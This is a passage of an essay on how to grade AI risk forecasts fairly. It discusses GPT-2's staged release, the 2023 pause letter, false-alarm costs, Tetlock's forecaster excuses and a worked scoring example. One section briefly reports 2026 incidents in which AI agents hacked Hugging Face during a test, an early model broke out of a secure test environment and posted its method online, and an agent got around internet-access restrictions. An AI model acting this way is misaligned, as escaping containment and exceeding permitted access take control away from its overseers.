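The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), doesn't use that phrase. It says that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It doesn't mention extinction or suggest that GPT-2 might act on its own. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model.

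Opinions were divided at the time. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought withholding the full GPT-2 model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the model, though its writer didn't claim to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

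OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave people time to study the risks and benefits. The full model came out in November, nine months after the announcement. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

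If OpenAI's warning meant that releasing GPT-2 would do serious harm, it was wrong as far as anyone can tell. The full model has been public since 2019, so withholding it can't have prevented the harm. If the warning meant that language models would soon make fake text and spam cheap to produce, and that GPT-2 might be good enough to start this, it was right about language models but premature about GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI also predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time.

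Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has given a similar verdict. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him comparing the decision to investing, where you can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $20.

OpenAI never said how likely it thought the harm was, so its warning is impossible to score and easy to exaggerate. The precaution caused little disruption, since it delayed one model by nine months, but it may also have achieved little. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that a staged release wasn't very useful for work that others could copy so easily, though it might set a precedent.

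In April 2026, critics again mocked the 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as too dangerous, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that no major developer had withheld a model on those grounds since GPT-2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus reminded readers of the 2019 episode and wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle", since it later added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay.

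The evidence was much better this time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Most of these figures come from Anthropic, but the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman independently noticed that AI-written security reports had suddenly become useful after months of being junk. Cybersecurity experts still disagreed about the most alarming claims.

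Marcus is right that a company can profit from calling its product dangerous. But Anthropic had said from the start that it planned to release models of this kind once it had developed safeguards. Releasing one with safeguards doesn't show that it would have been safe without them.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Russell, Elon Musk and Marcus. The labs did not pause, and none of the more powerful models that followed has caused a catastrophe. In late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because new systems "keep being released and keep not ending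 the world".

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said that labs should build powerful AI only when they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable. It didn't predict a disaster or give a date or probability for one. A person could sign it while believing that the next model was 99% likely to be harmless, just as a person can demand a bridge inspection without expecting the bridge to fall.

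Critics can still fairly object to the letter's urgency. It called for an immediate pause, which made sense only if the next six months mattered a great deal, and nothing since has shown that they did. Anyone who signed because they expected the next generation of models to be catastrophic was wrong. It is unclear from the letter how many signatories expected this.

Some people proposed strict rules too early. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended outside audits and tight security for models trained with as little as 10²³ FLOP, although Meta had already publicly released one trained with more. Critics can reasonably treat this proposal as a sign that the group overestimated the danger of those models, even though it was not a prediction.

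By contrast, it is too early to accuse Geoffrey Hinton of a false alarm. He said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would probably arrive in 5 to 20 years, so that forecast can't fail until 2043.

### What the incidents of 2026 bear on

The pause letter also made a claim about the present, saying that labs were racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Two incidents are strong evidence for the last part of that claim. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a secure test environment, got access to the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. Warnings that AI would learn to find and exploit software flaws have also come true.

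These incidents provide almost no evidence about OpenAI's fears in 2019, which were about people misusing AI-generated text. They also don't settle whether the largest warnings are right, because they don't show when superintelligence will arrive or whether people could contain it. An AI that breaks the rules during a test may have no aims that last beyond the test, and a company that loses control of some agents for a few days may regain it.

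The 2026 incidents count somewhat in favour of those who gave the larger warnings. They should have surprised forecasters who thought companies would easily keep AI under control, but not those who thought control would be hard. However, many people who put the chance of extinction below 1% also expected AI agents to misbehave, so the incidents hardly favour Hubinger over them.

### What a false alarm costs

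A warning can be justified even if it will probably prove false. A precaution that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 units is worth taking whenever the probability of the danger is above 2%. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 5% should recommend it, even though she expects 19 out of 20 such warnings to be false alarms. Over 20 such warnings, the precautions would cost 20 units and prevent one loss of 50 units on average, for a net gain of 30 units.

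The threshold changes with the precaution. If the precaution works only half the time, the risk has to be above 4% to justify it. If it always works but costs 10 units, the risk has to be above 20%. This is one reason GPT-2 is a poor guide to other decisions about AI. Delaying one model for nine months does little harm, while stopping all development of advanced AI for a decade could delay new medicines that would save many lives. A 5% risk may justify one of these and not the other, depending on how much harm each would prevent.

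The calculation also assumes that people keep listening after nineteen false alarms. Researchers have studied whether they do using American tornado warnings, around three-quarters of which have been false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The study controlled for other differences between areas, but a study of this kind can't rule out that some remained.

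Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people who lived in areas with tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or protect themselves in other ways. Their impressions of how often the warnings were false had little to do with the actual rates, so false alarms may change what people do even when people don't track them accurately.

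Lost trust does the most damage when it leads people to ignore better warnings. In the example above, the twenty weak warnings gain people 30 units. Suppose the same forecaster later gives five warnings of dangers with a 50% probability, where the precaution again uses 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50. Each of these warnings gains people 24 units, so the five together gain 120. If the earlier false alarms lead more than a quarter of people to ignore the later warnings, the loss is more than the 30 units gained, and she should have kept quiet about the 5% dangers.

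AI forecasters face a harder version of this problem because they share a reputation. If a campaigner says the next model will kill everyone and it doesn't, the public may trust every AI safety researcher a little less, including those who disagreed with him. He gets all the attention from his warning but only part of the distrust that follows.

Forecasters can limit the trust they lose after false alarms by giving probabilities. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide repeatedly whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with computer advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on how often participants followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions. If this also holds for AI,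 a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of disaster should lose less trust when nothing happens than one who only warns of danger. However, treating roads is a routine decision with quick feedback, and people won't have repeated trials with superintelligence.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years and enormous sums on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people now remember the "Y2K bug" as a hoax.

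There is good evidence that the Y2K bug was real, because engineers could set a computer's clock to a minute before midnight on 31 December 1999 and see what failed. It is less clear whether the repairs had to be so extensive, since countries that did much less also had few problems. Those countries may have relied less on computers, or used software that American companies had already fixed. So the repairs probably prevented many failures, but we can't infer that they prevented a catastrophe just because few problems occurred.

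Pollution, which Landau-Taylor counts among the failed apocalypses, is a similar case. He writes that industry solved the problem, and that most wealthy countries required companies to install the necessary equipment in the 1970s. Those countries acted partly because people had raised the alarm. The forecasters who said pollution would make the world uninhabitable were wrong, but some may have correctly described what would have happened if nobody had acted.

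Anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim that their warning prevented it, so this defence is easy to abuse. Someone who makes the claim should be able to say who changed what because of the warning, and point to a case where people didn't make the change and the harm occurred. The Y2K warnings meet this standard for individual computers, but the GPT-2 warnings don't, because OpenAI eventually released the full model and found no strong evidence of misuse.

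The same question will arise about the training pauses of 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the company's restrictions on internet access. If no worse incident follows, some people will say that the pauses worked and others that there was never any danger. A quiet year alone would support both claims about equally well. OpenAI could provide better evidence by running the same tests on its agents with and without the safeguards it added. If only the agents without them break out, the safeguards deserve credit. It would also help to know whether companies that didn't pause had more incidents.

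### Forecasts that nobody could confirm

Landau-Taylor's list of apocalypses could never have included a prediction of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to compile it. Some philosophers think this makes our record of survival misleading. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of suffering a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, 500 planets escape it, 50 suffer it and survive, and 450 are left empty. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, or about 9%, have the disaster in their historical records. People who used those records to estimate the risk would get about 9% instead of the true 50%.

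The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias what we learn from the historical record. We can see the appeal of his view by adding another 1,000 planets where the chance of the disaster is only 10%. About 900 of these escape it, compared with about 500 in the more dangerous group. For people on a planet with no disaster in its records, the odds are therefore 1.8 to 1 that theirs is one of the safer planets. An ordinary calculation that ignores the shadow, dividing 90% by 50%, gives the same odds.

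People who accept the shadow argument would say that the inhabitants must treat their own survival as given. Among planets with survivors, 99% of the safer group and 91% of the more dangerous group have clean records. The odds are then only about 1.1 to 1, so a clean record is almost no evidence of which group their planet belongs to. The dispute is over whether our being alive counts as evidence. It seems to in the example, because the dangerous planets have fewer people left. But we have only one Earth, and philosophers disagree about whether we should reason as if it had been picked from many planets.

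Whether we count our survival as evidence makes little difference to judging AI forecasts so far. Ten years without an AI catastrophe slightly support the forecasters who thought one very unlikely if survival counts, and support nobody if it doesn't. People survive smaller accidents, so we can count those either way. If AI is very dangerous, we should expect to see a good number of break-ins and narrow escapes before a catastrophe.

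Sceptics also complain that extinction forecasts are unfalsifiable. Landau-Taylor writes that the most careful prophets speak only of possible scenarios, and so are "never publicly proven wrong". He gives two examples from AI, Ajeya Cotra's caveats about biological anchors and the note that AI 2027 added about its title. Neither is a very good example, since people have checked Cotra's inputs and AI 2027's predictions and found errors in both.

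The complaint is fairer when aimed at Yudkowsky, who avoids giving dates, as Landau-Taylor also points out. A forecast that extinction will happen eventually can never be proven wrong, whereas a forecast with a date can, because people will still be around to notice if it fails.

A forecaster who doesn't know the date can still say how her confidence should fall over time. Suppose she is 90% sure that AI will cause a catastrophe within fifty years and thinks every year equally likely. If nothing has happened after 25 years, she should be 82% sure that it will happen in the remaining 25. If nothing has happened after 45 years, she should be 47% sure that it will happen in the last five. If she is still 90% sure at that point, she must have found new evidence or failed to update.

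Sceptics can make unfalsifiable claims too. One example is the prediction that AI will never wipe out humanity, because no one would be alive to see it fail.

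## How to grade a forecast fairly and tell an explanation from an excuse

Forecasters who turn out wrong usually give a reason, and some of the reasons are good. Philip Tetlock collected many of these reasons during a study of 284 political and economic experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in a piece with the same title, Tetlock gave the experts three possible outcomes for each event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, and Tetlock tracked the results for almost twenty years.

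Tetlock's main finding was that the experts were overconfident. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time. People often summarise the study by saying that pundits did no better than a chimp throwing darts. Slate Star Codex, Alexander's earlier blog, calls this generally true but adds that a small group did slightly better than chance. These were the "foxes", who draw on many ideas, while "hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea. Dan Gardner and Tetlock wrote in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the hedgehog style was associated with the worst forecasts. The chimp comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Tetlock avoided questions with obvious answers, and the experts clearly beat undergraduates who had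 read short briefings.

When forecasts failed, Tetlock asked the experts why. He sorted their answers into seven defences, which are easy to recognise in arguments about AI.

| Defence | An AI forecaster's version | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I said 2027 if nobody slowed down, and they did." | The original forecast includes the condition |
| An outside shock intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips." | The forecast left room for shocks |
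| It nearly happened | "They were a month away." | Documents from the time show how close it was |
| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming." | The expected early steps have happened |
| The subject is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI." | The original forecast was very uncertain |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late." | She said then that she was erring on the safe side |
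| An unlikely outcome happened | "I only said 80%." | Her other 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time |

Any of these defences can be true. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum with 49.4% of the vote, so an expert who had predicted their victory could fairly say it nearly happened. But Tetlock found that experts used such defences more when they had been wrong than when they had been right. An expert who had predicted the separatists' defeat was also lucky, but had little reason to mention it. Tetlock had asked some experts in advance how far they would change their minds if their forecasts turned out wrong. Those who were wrong changed their minds less than they had said they would.

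People can feel vindicated by an event that none of them foresaw. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s American liberals feared Ronald Reagan would push the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought it would never change. Neither group expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but afterwards almost everyone felt they had been right in some way.

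### The flood that never came

People who mock forecasters for postponing a date sometimes compare them to a doomsday cult. Much of what people believe about such cults comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined the group. According to the book, when nothing happened, Martin announced that the group's goodness had saved the world, and followers who had avoided publicity began eagerly looking for converts. Festinger used the case as a leading example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

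*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date, through press releases, magazine articles and a planned book. The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots, and the psychologists treated this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they presented this as energetic recruiting.

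The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. It was only after this that she wrote the message that the flood had been called off.

Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the group broke up. Kelly counts this as recanting, but it also sounds like an excuse, since Martin had repeatedly sent her followers into the backyard to be picked up. Her follower Charles Laughead's explanation, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", sounds even more like an excuse.

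The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the failure. He doesn't think the study's flaws undermine cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to. A reader in the forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* also suspected Kelly of overselling, but admitted not having read the documents. Kelly also cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies did not lead to more recruiting and often reduced it. The Martin case is therefore poor support for the idea that failed prophets become more fervent. But it shows people giving up a specific prediction while keeping the general belief behind it, which AI forecasters could do too.

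### Three tests for an excuse

A qualification deserves much more credit if the forecaster stated it before the outcome. Lifland and his colleagues did this by making their 2027 date conditional on nobody substantially slowing AI development. Someone who adds the same condition in 2028 may be right about why her forecast failed, but it still failed. Forecasts also have to account for shocks. A forecaster who gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 left only 10% for everything that could prevent it, including wars, recessions and new laws. If a war then prevents it, she should still be scored on the full 90%.

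It also helps to ask whether the forecaster would have made the same qualification if her forecast had come true. Suppose she predicted that AI would score 90% on a test, the best score was 80%, and she now says the test is badly designed. If she would have celebrated a 90% score on it, her complaint is an excuse. In Nonrival's *Learning from forecasts that don't turn out well*, the psychologist Don Moore advises forecasters to ask what they can learn from an outcome whether they were right or wrong. A forecaster who also looked for faults in her successes would be more believable when she explained a failure.

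This test has exceptions. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI by 2030 if nobody slows AI development, and governments then slow it. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, she can fairly say that her condition was not met. If it does, she can claim some credit, because the slowdown should have made it less likely.

A forecaster who has learned something should usually be able to say which probability she has changed. Suppose she gives AGI an 80% chance by the end of 2026, and when it doesn't arrive, 80% by 2029 and then 80% by 2032. A rival says 20% each time. Each failure favours the rival by a factor of four, so after three he is ahead by a factor of 64. If she had lowered her second forecast to 50% and her third to 30%, he would be ahead by a factor of only about 7. She could say "only the timing was off" in both cases, but in the second she has acted on her mistake. If she had given AGI only a 10%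 chance by 2026, its failure to arrive would give her little reason to change her mind, but she should still be able to say what would.

### Grading one forecast from start to finish

Suppose a lawyer called Ines writes on her blog in March 2024: "Unless the courts stop AI companies from training on case law, I'd give a 70% chance that AI will be drafting most routine contracts at big law firms by the end of 2025." In January 2026 a critic posts that Ines said AI would have replaced lawyers by now.

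The grader first finds the original post and its date, preferably in a web archive, since people edit old posts. Ines wrote about routine contracts and never said that AI would replace lawyers, so the critic is attacking a claim she didn't make.

Next, before looking up the answer, the grader decides what Ines's words mean and which source to use. "Most" means more than half, "big law firms" means the country's hundred largest, and the source will be the bar association's yearly survey. "Drafting" is harder to define, because it could mean that AI writes the first draft or that it helps at any stage. The grader chooses the first meaning, because most readers in 2024 would have understood it that way, and records the other as an alternative. The survey then shows that AI wrote the first draft of 38% of routine contracts and helped with 61%. The forecast fails, though it would have succeeded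 on the looser reading.

Even a carefully worded question can leave the forecasters' meaning unclear. The AI Digest's survey asked about AI companies' annualised revenue, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI checked respondents' 33 explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to revenue over the full year, and 22 to neither.

The grader then looks for the rest of Ines's probability distribution. In a podcast the same month, she had given 25% by the end of 2024 and 90% by the end of 2027. She had therefore given a 30% chance to what happened in 2025, and had put 20% on 2026 and 2027.

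The grader can learn little about Ines from one forecast, so the grader collects all twelve of her forecasts about AI and law. Ten have a date and a probability. The grader lists the other two as too vague to grade, because leaving them out would hide how often she is vague.

Before scoring the contracts forecast, the grader has to check its condition. Ines blames her miss on an October 2025 ruling that barred one small company from using one publisher's case law. She did state the condition beforehand, but it was about AI companies in general, and the ruling didn't affect the main suppliers. The condition was met, so the forecast counts. If the courts had stopped all of them, the grader would have marked the forecast void.

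Ines's Brier score for this forecast is 0.49, where lower is better. A law professor who said 20% gets 0.04. For a simple baseline, the grader finds that one in ten earlier legal technologies had spread to most large firms this quickly. A forecast of 10% based on that rate would have scored 0.01. But across all ten forecasts, Ines averages 0.16 and the baseline 0.21, so readers would still have done better to rely on her. The professor forecast only four of the ten events, so the grader compares the professor with Ines only on those four.

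Experts' scores need a baseline too. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* reports that experts scored 0.07 when forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead, but someone who always predicted no change might have done as well.

The grader reports accuracy, reasoning and blame separately. Ines's forecast was inaccurate. Her reasoning was careless, because she relied on a software company's survey of its own customers even though the bar association had already published much lower figures. She deserves little blame, since she named her source and was writing a free blog.

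The political scientist Robert Jervis reached a similarly mixed verdict on the American intelligence agencies' judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, concluding that it was both reasonable and wrong. Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* reprints a passage about his conclusion. According to the passage, people find it hard to decide whether a judgement was reasonable, so they decide whether it was correct and think they have answered the harder question. Jervis still didn't excuse the agencies, because he thought better analysis would have made them less certain.

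Finally, the grader sends Ines the draft. She points to a post from June 2024 in which she lowered her forecast to 50%, which would score 0.25. The grader lists this score next to the original, with both dates. Ines also says she was only a little early, and now gives a 60% chance for the end of 2026. The grader publishes her reply but doesn't change the verdict on 2025.

### Scenarios, faulty benchmarks and changing definitions

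A scenario makes many claims that depend on one another. One step in AI 2027 is from an AI that matches the best human researchers to one that far surpasses them. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the blogger Taylor Lunt explains that the AI 2027 team expected this step to take humans 19 years, and expected AI researchers to make progress 25 times as fast. At a constant 25 times human speed, the step would take about nine months, but at 2.5 times it would take more than seven years. Lunt fairly asks why the number should be 25 and not 2.5 or 2,500.

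Graders can test this step only after the earlier ones have happened. If no AI matches the best researchers by 2027, the forecast date was wrong, but the 25-fold speed-up is still untested. A fair report would list which steps failed, which succeeded and which nobody can test yet.

Sceptics also make linked predictions. Lunt made about twenty, including that language models would plateau, that AI would not take many jobs except in a few fields, and that useful humanoid robots would not appear. A few wrong predictions in such a long list wouldn't show that his general view was wrong. But most of the predictions follow from his belief in a plateau, so if he is right about that, he may get fifteen right from one insight. Graders should therefore score the plateau separately and give him only a little extra credit for the predictions that follow from it.

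Benchmarks can change after people make their forecasts. Epoch AI first reported that the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6%. The survey's median forecast was 60%. Suppose a rival had forecast 75%. The median is closer to the first figure (off by 6.3 points, against the rival's 8.7), but the rival is closer to the revised one (off by 2.4 points, against 12.6). A survey should specify in advance which figure will count. If it doesn't, the grader should report both results and shouldn't accept a correction only when it helps one side.

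On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, the final score covered only five of the seven tasks that respondents had been asked about. Graders can't correct exactly for such a mismatch, but they can say how much the missing tasks might matter. Some respondents also made an error that didn't depend on the outcome, by predicting scores above 1.82, the highest that the survey's background information suggested was possible.

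Definitions of AGI cause more trouble because people can change them without noticing. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Metaculus has one question on "weakly general" AI, whose requirements include playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and another on a stronger AGI that must be able to assemble a model car. An AI could transform office work without being able to assemble a model car, so someone who forecast one kind of AGI shouldn't be graded on another.

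A forecast should be graded by the definition it was made with, though people sometimes have good reasons to change that definition later. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. Hofstadter could reasonably conclude that chess was a poor test of intelligence, but his prediction had still been wrong. The same rule applies to a sceptic who adopts a stricter definition after AI meets the old one, and to an enthusiast who adopts a looser one to announce that AGI has arrived on time.

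### Bets, platforms and collaboration between opponents

A bet requires both sides to agree on the claim, the deadline and the judge. The Long Now Foundation runs Long Bets, a site meant to make public figures' reputations better match their records. The winner's charity gets the money. In the site's first bet, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They agreed in advance on rules for long interviews with human judges, so there will be less to argue about.

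Bets are weaker evidence of people's beliefs than they seem. At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage pledged $20,000 to charity if AI could not do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, and Gary Marcus pledged $2,000 if it could. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if he gives AI more than about a 91% chance of succeeding. It favours Marcus at any lower estimate, so he could have accepted even if he thought AI would probably succeed. Brundage may have offered generous odds just to get a bet.

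People may also disagree about the distant future without disagreeing about anything that will happen soon. *Hurdles* notes that long discussions in late 2021 between researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and others didn't lead to a string of $100,000 bets.

Prediction platforms collect forecasts from many people. On Metaculus, forecasters publish probabilities and can revise them until the question closes, which leaves a dated record for graders. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability.

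Market prices are unreliable for distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has not arrived, and a trader knows that it won't. Money in a savings account at 4% a year would grow by 48% by then, so buying the contract is better than saving only if it costs less than 68 cents. The market could show a 32% chance of AGI, and she would have no financial reason to correct it. A platform can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up.

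*Hurdles* also criticized platforms in 2023 for paying forecasters badly or not at all, and Metaculus for scoring that had encouraged people to answer many questions quickly. Competing for a high score can discourage people from sharing what they know, though grouping them into teams helps. The choice of forecasters also matters. The group Samotsvety expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters selected by the Forecasting Research Institute, so forecasters don't have a single opinion that can settle an argument.

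In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and try to agree in advance on which results would count for each side. *Tetlock CV Oct 2025* (Tetlock, 2025) lists one in press on whether indirect measures of racial attitudes predict discrimination. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published one on AI, with Tetlock among the researchers. Its 22 participants spent weeks looking for questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% and the sceptical group with 0.12%, and neither had moved far towards the other.

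The participants in the collaboration expected that the answer to one of their best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. So events before 2030 may do little to settle the dispute, even between people who are trying to be fair. The two groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come. But twenty-two people are too few to represent either side, and most people who argue about AI in public will never spend weeks with their opponents.

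### What critics owe the people they criticise

A critic who calls someone's forecast absurd should give a probability of his own. If the forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2027 and the critic gave it 5%, its failure to arrive by then favours the critic by a factor of only 1.19. A critic who had to publish both numbers might claim less. He can point out an arithmetic error or an unsupported assumption without giving a probability, but he needs one to claim that his forecast was better.

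Lunt went further than most critics by publishing dated predictions, but he gave few probabilities. Some of his claims are easy to check, such as that by July 2027 AI won't let a studio make a game of 2025 quality in a month. Others, such as that nothing "particularly scary" will happen, are subjective. He also admits he didn't read all 193 pages of research behind AI 2027. That is honest, and a critic can refute one argument without reading the rest. But he then says that the authors' uncertainty doesn't change "the fact that they're predicting doomsday in ~2027", which leaves out most of the probability they gave to later dates.

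Critics should also quote the original words with their date, and look for the forecaster's successes as well as failures. They should grade people they agree with by the same rules. They can easily check this by replacing the forecaster's name with an ally's and seeing whether the verdict still seems fair. Critics who get something wrong should post the correction where they posted the attack, because few people who saw the attack will look for a correction elsewhere.

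How much work a critic should do depends on the claim. A critic who says that one prediction was wrong needs only the prediction and the outcome, but one who says that a forecaster's record makes her unfit to advise a government should have gone through every step that Ines's grader did, including asking the forecaster for a reply.
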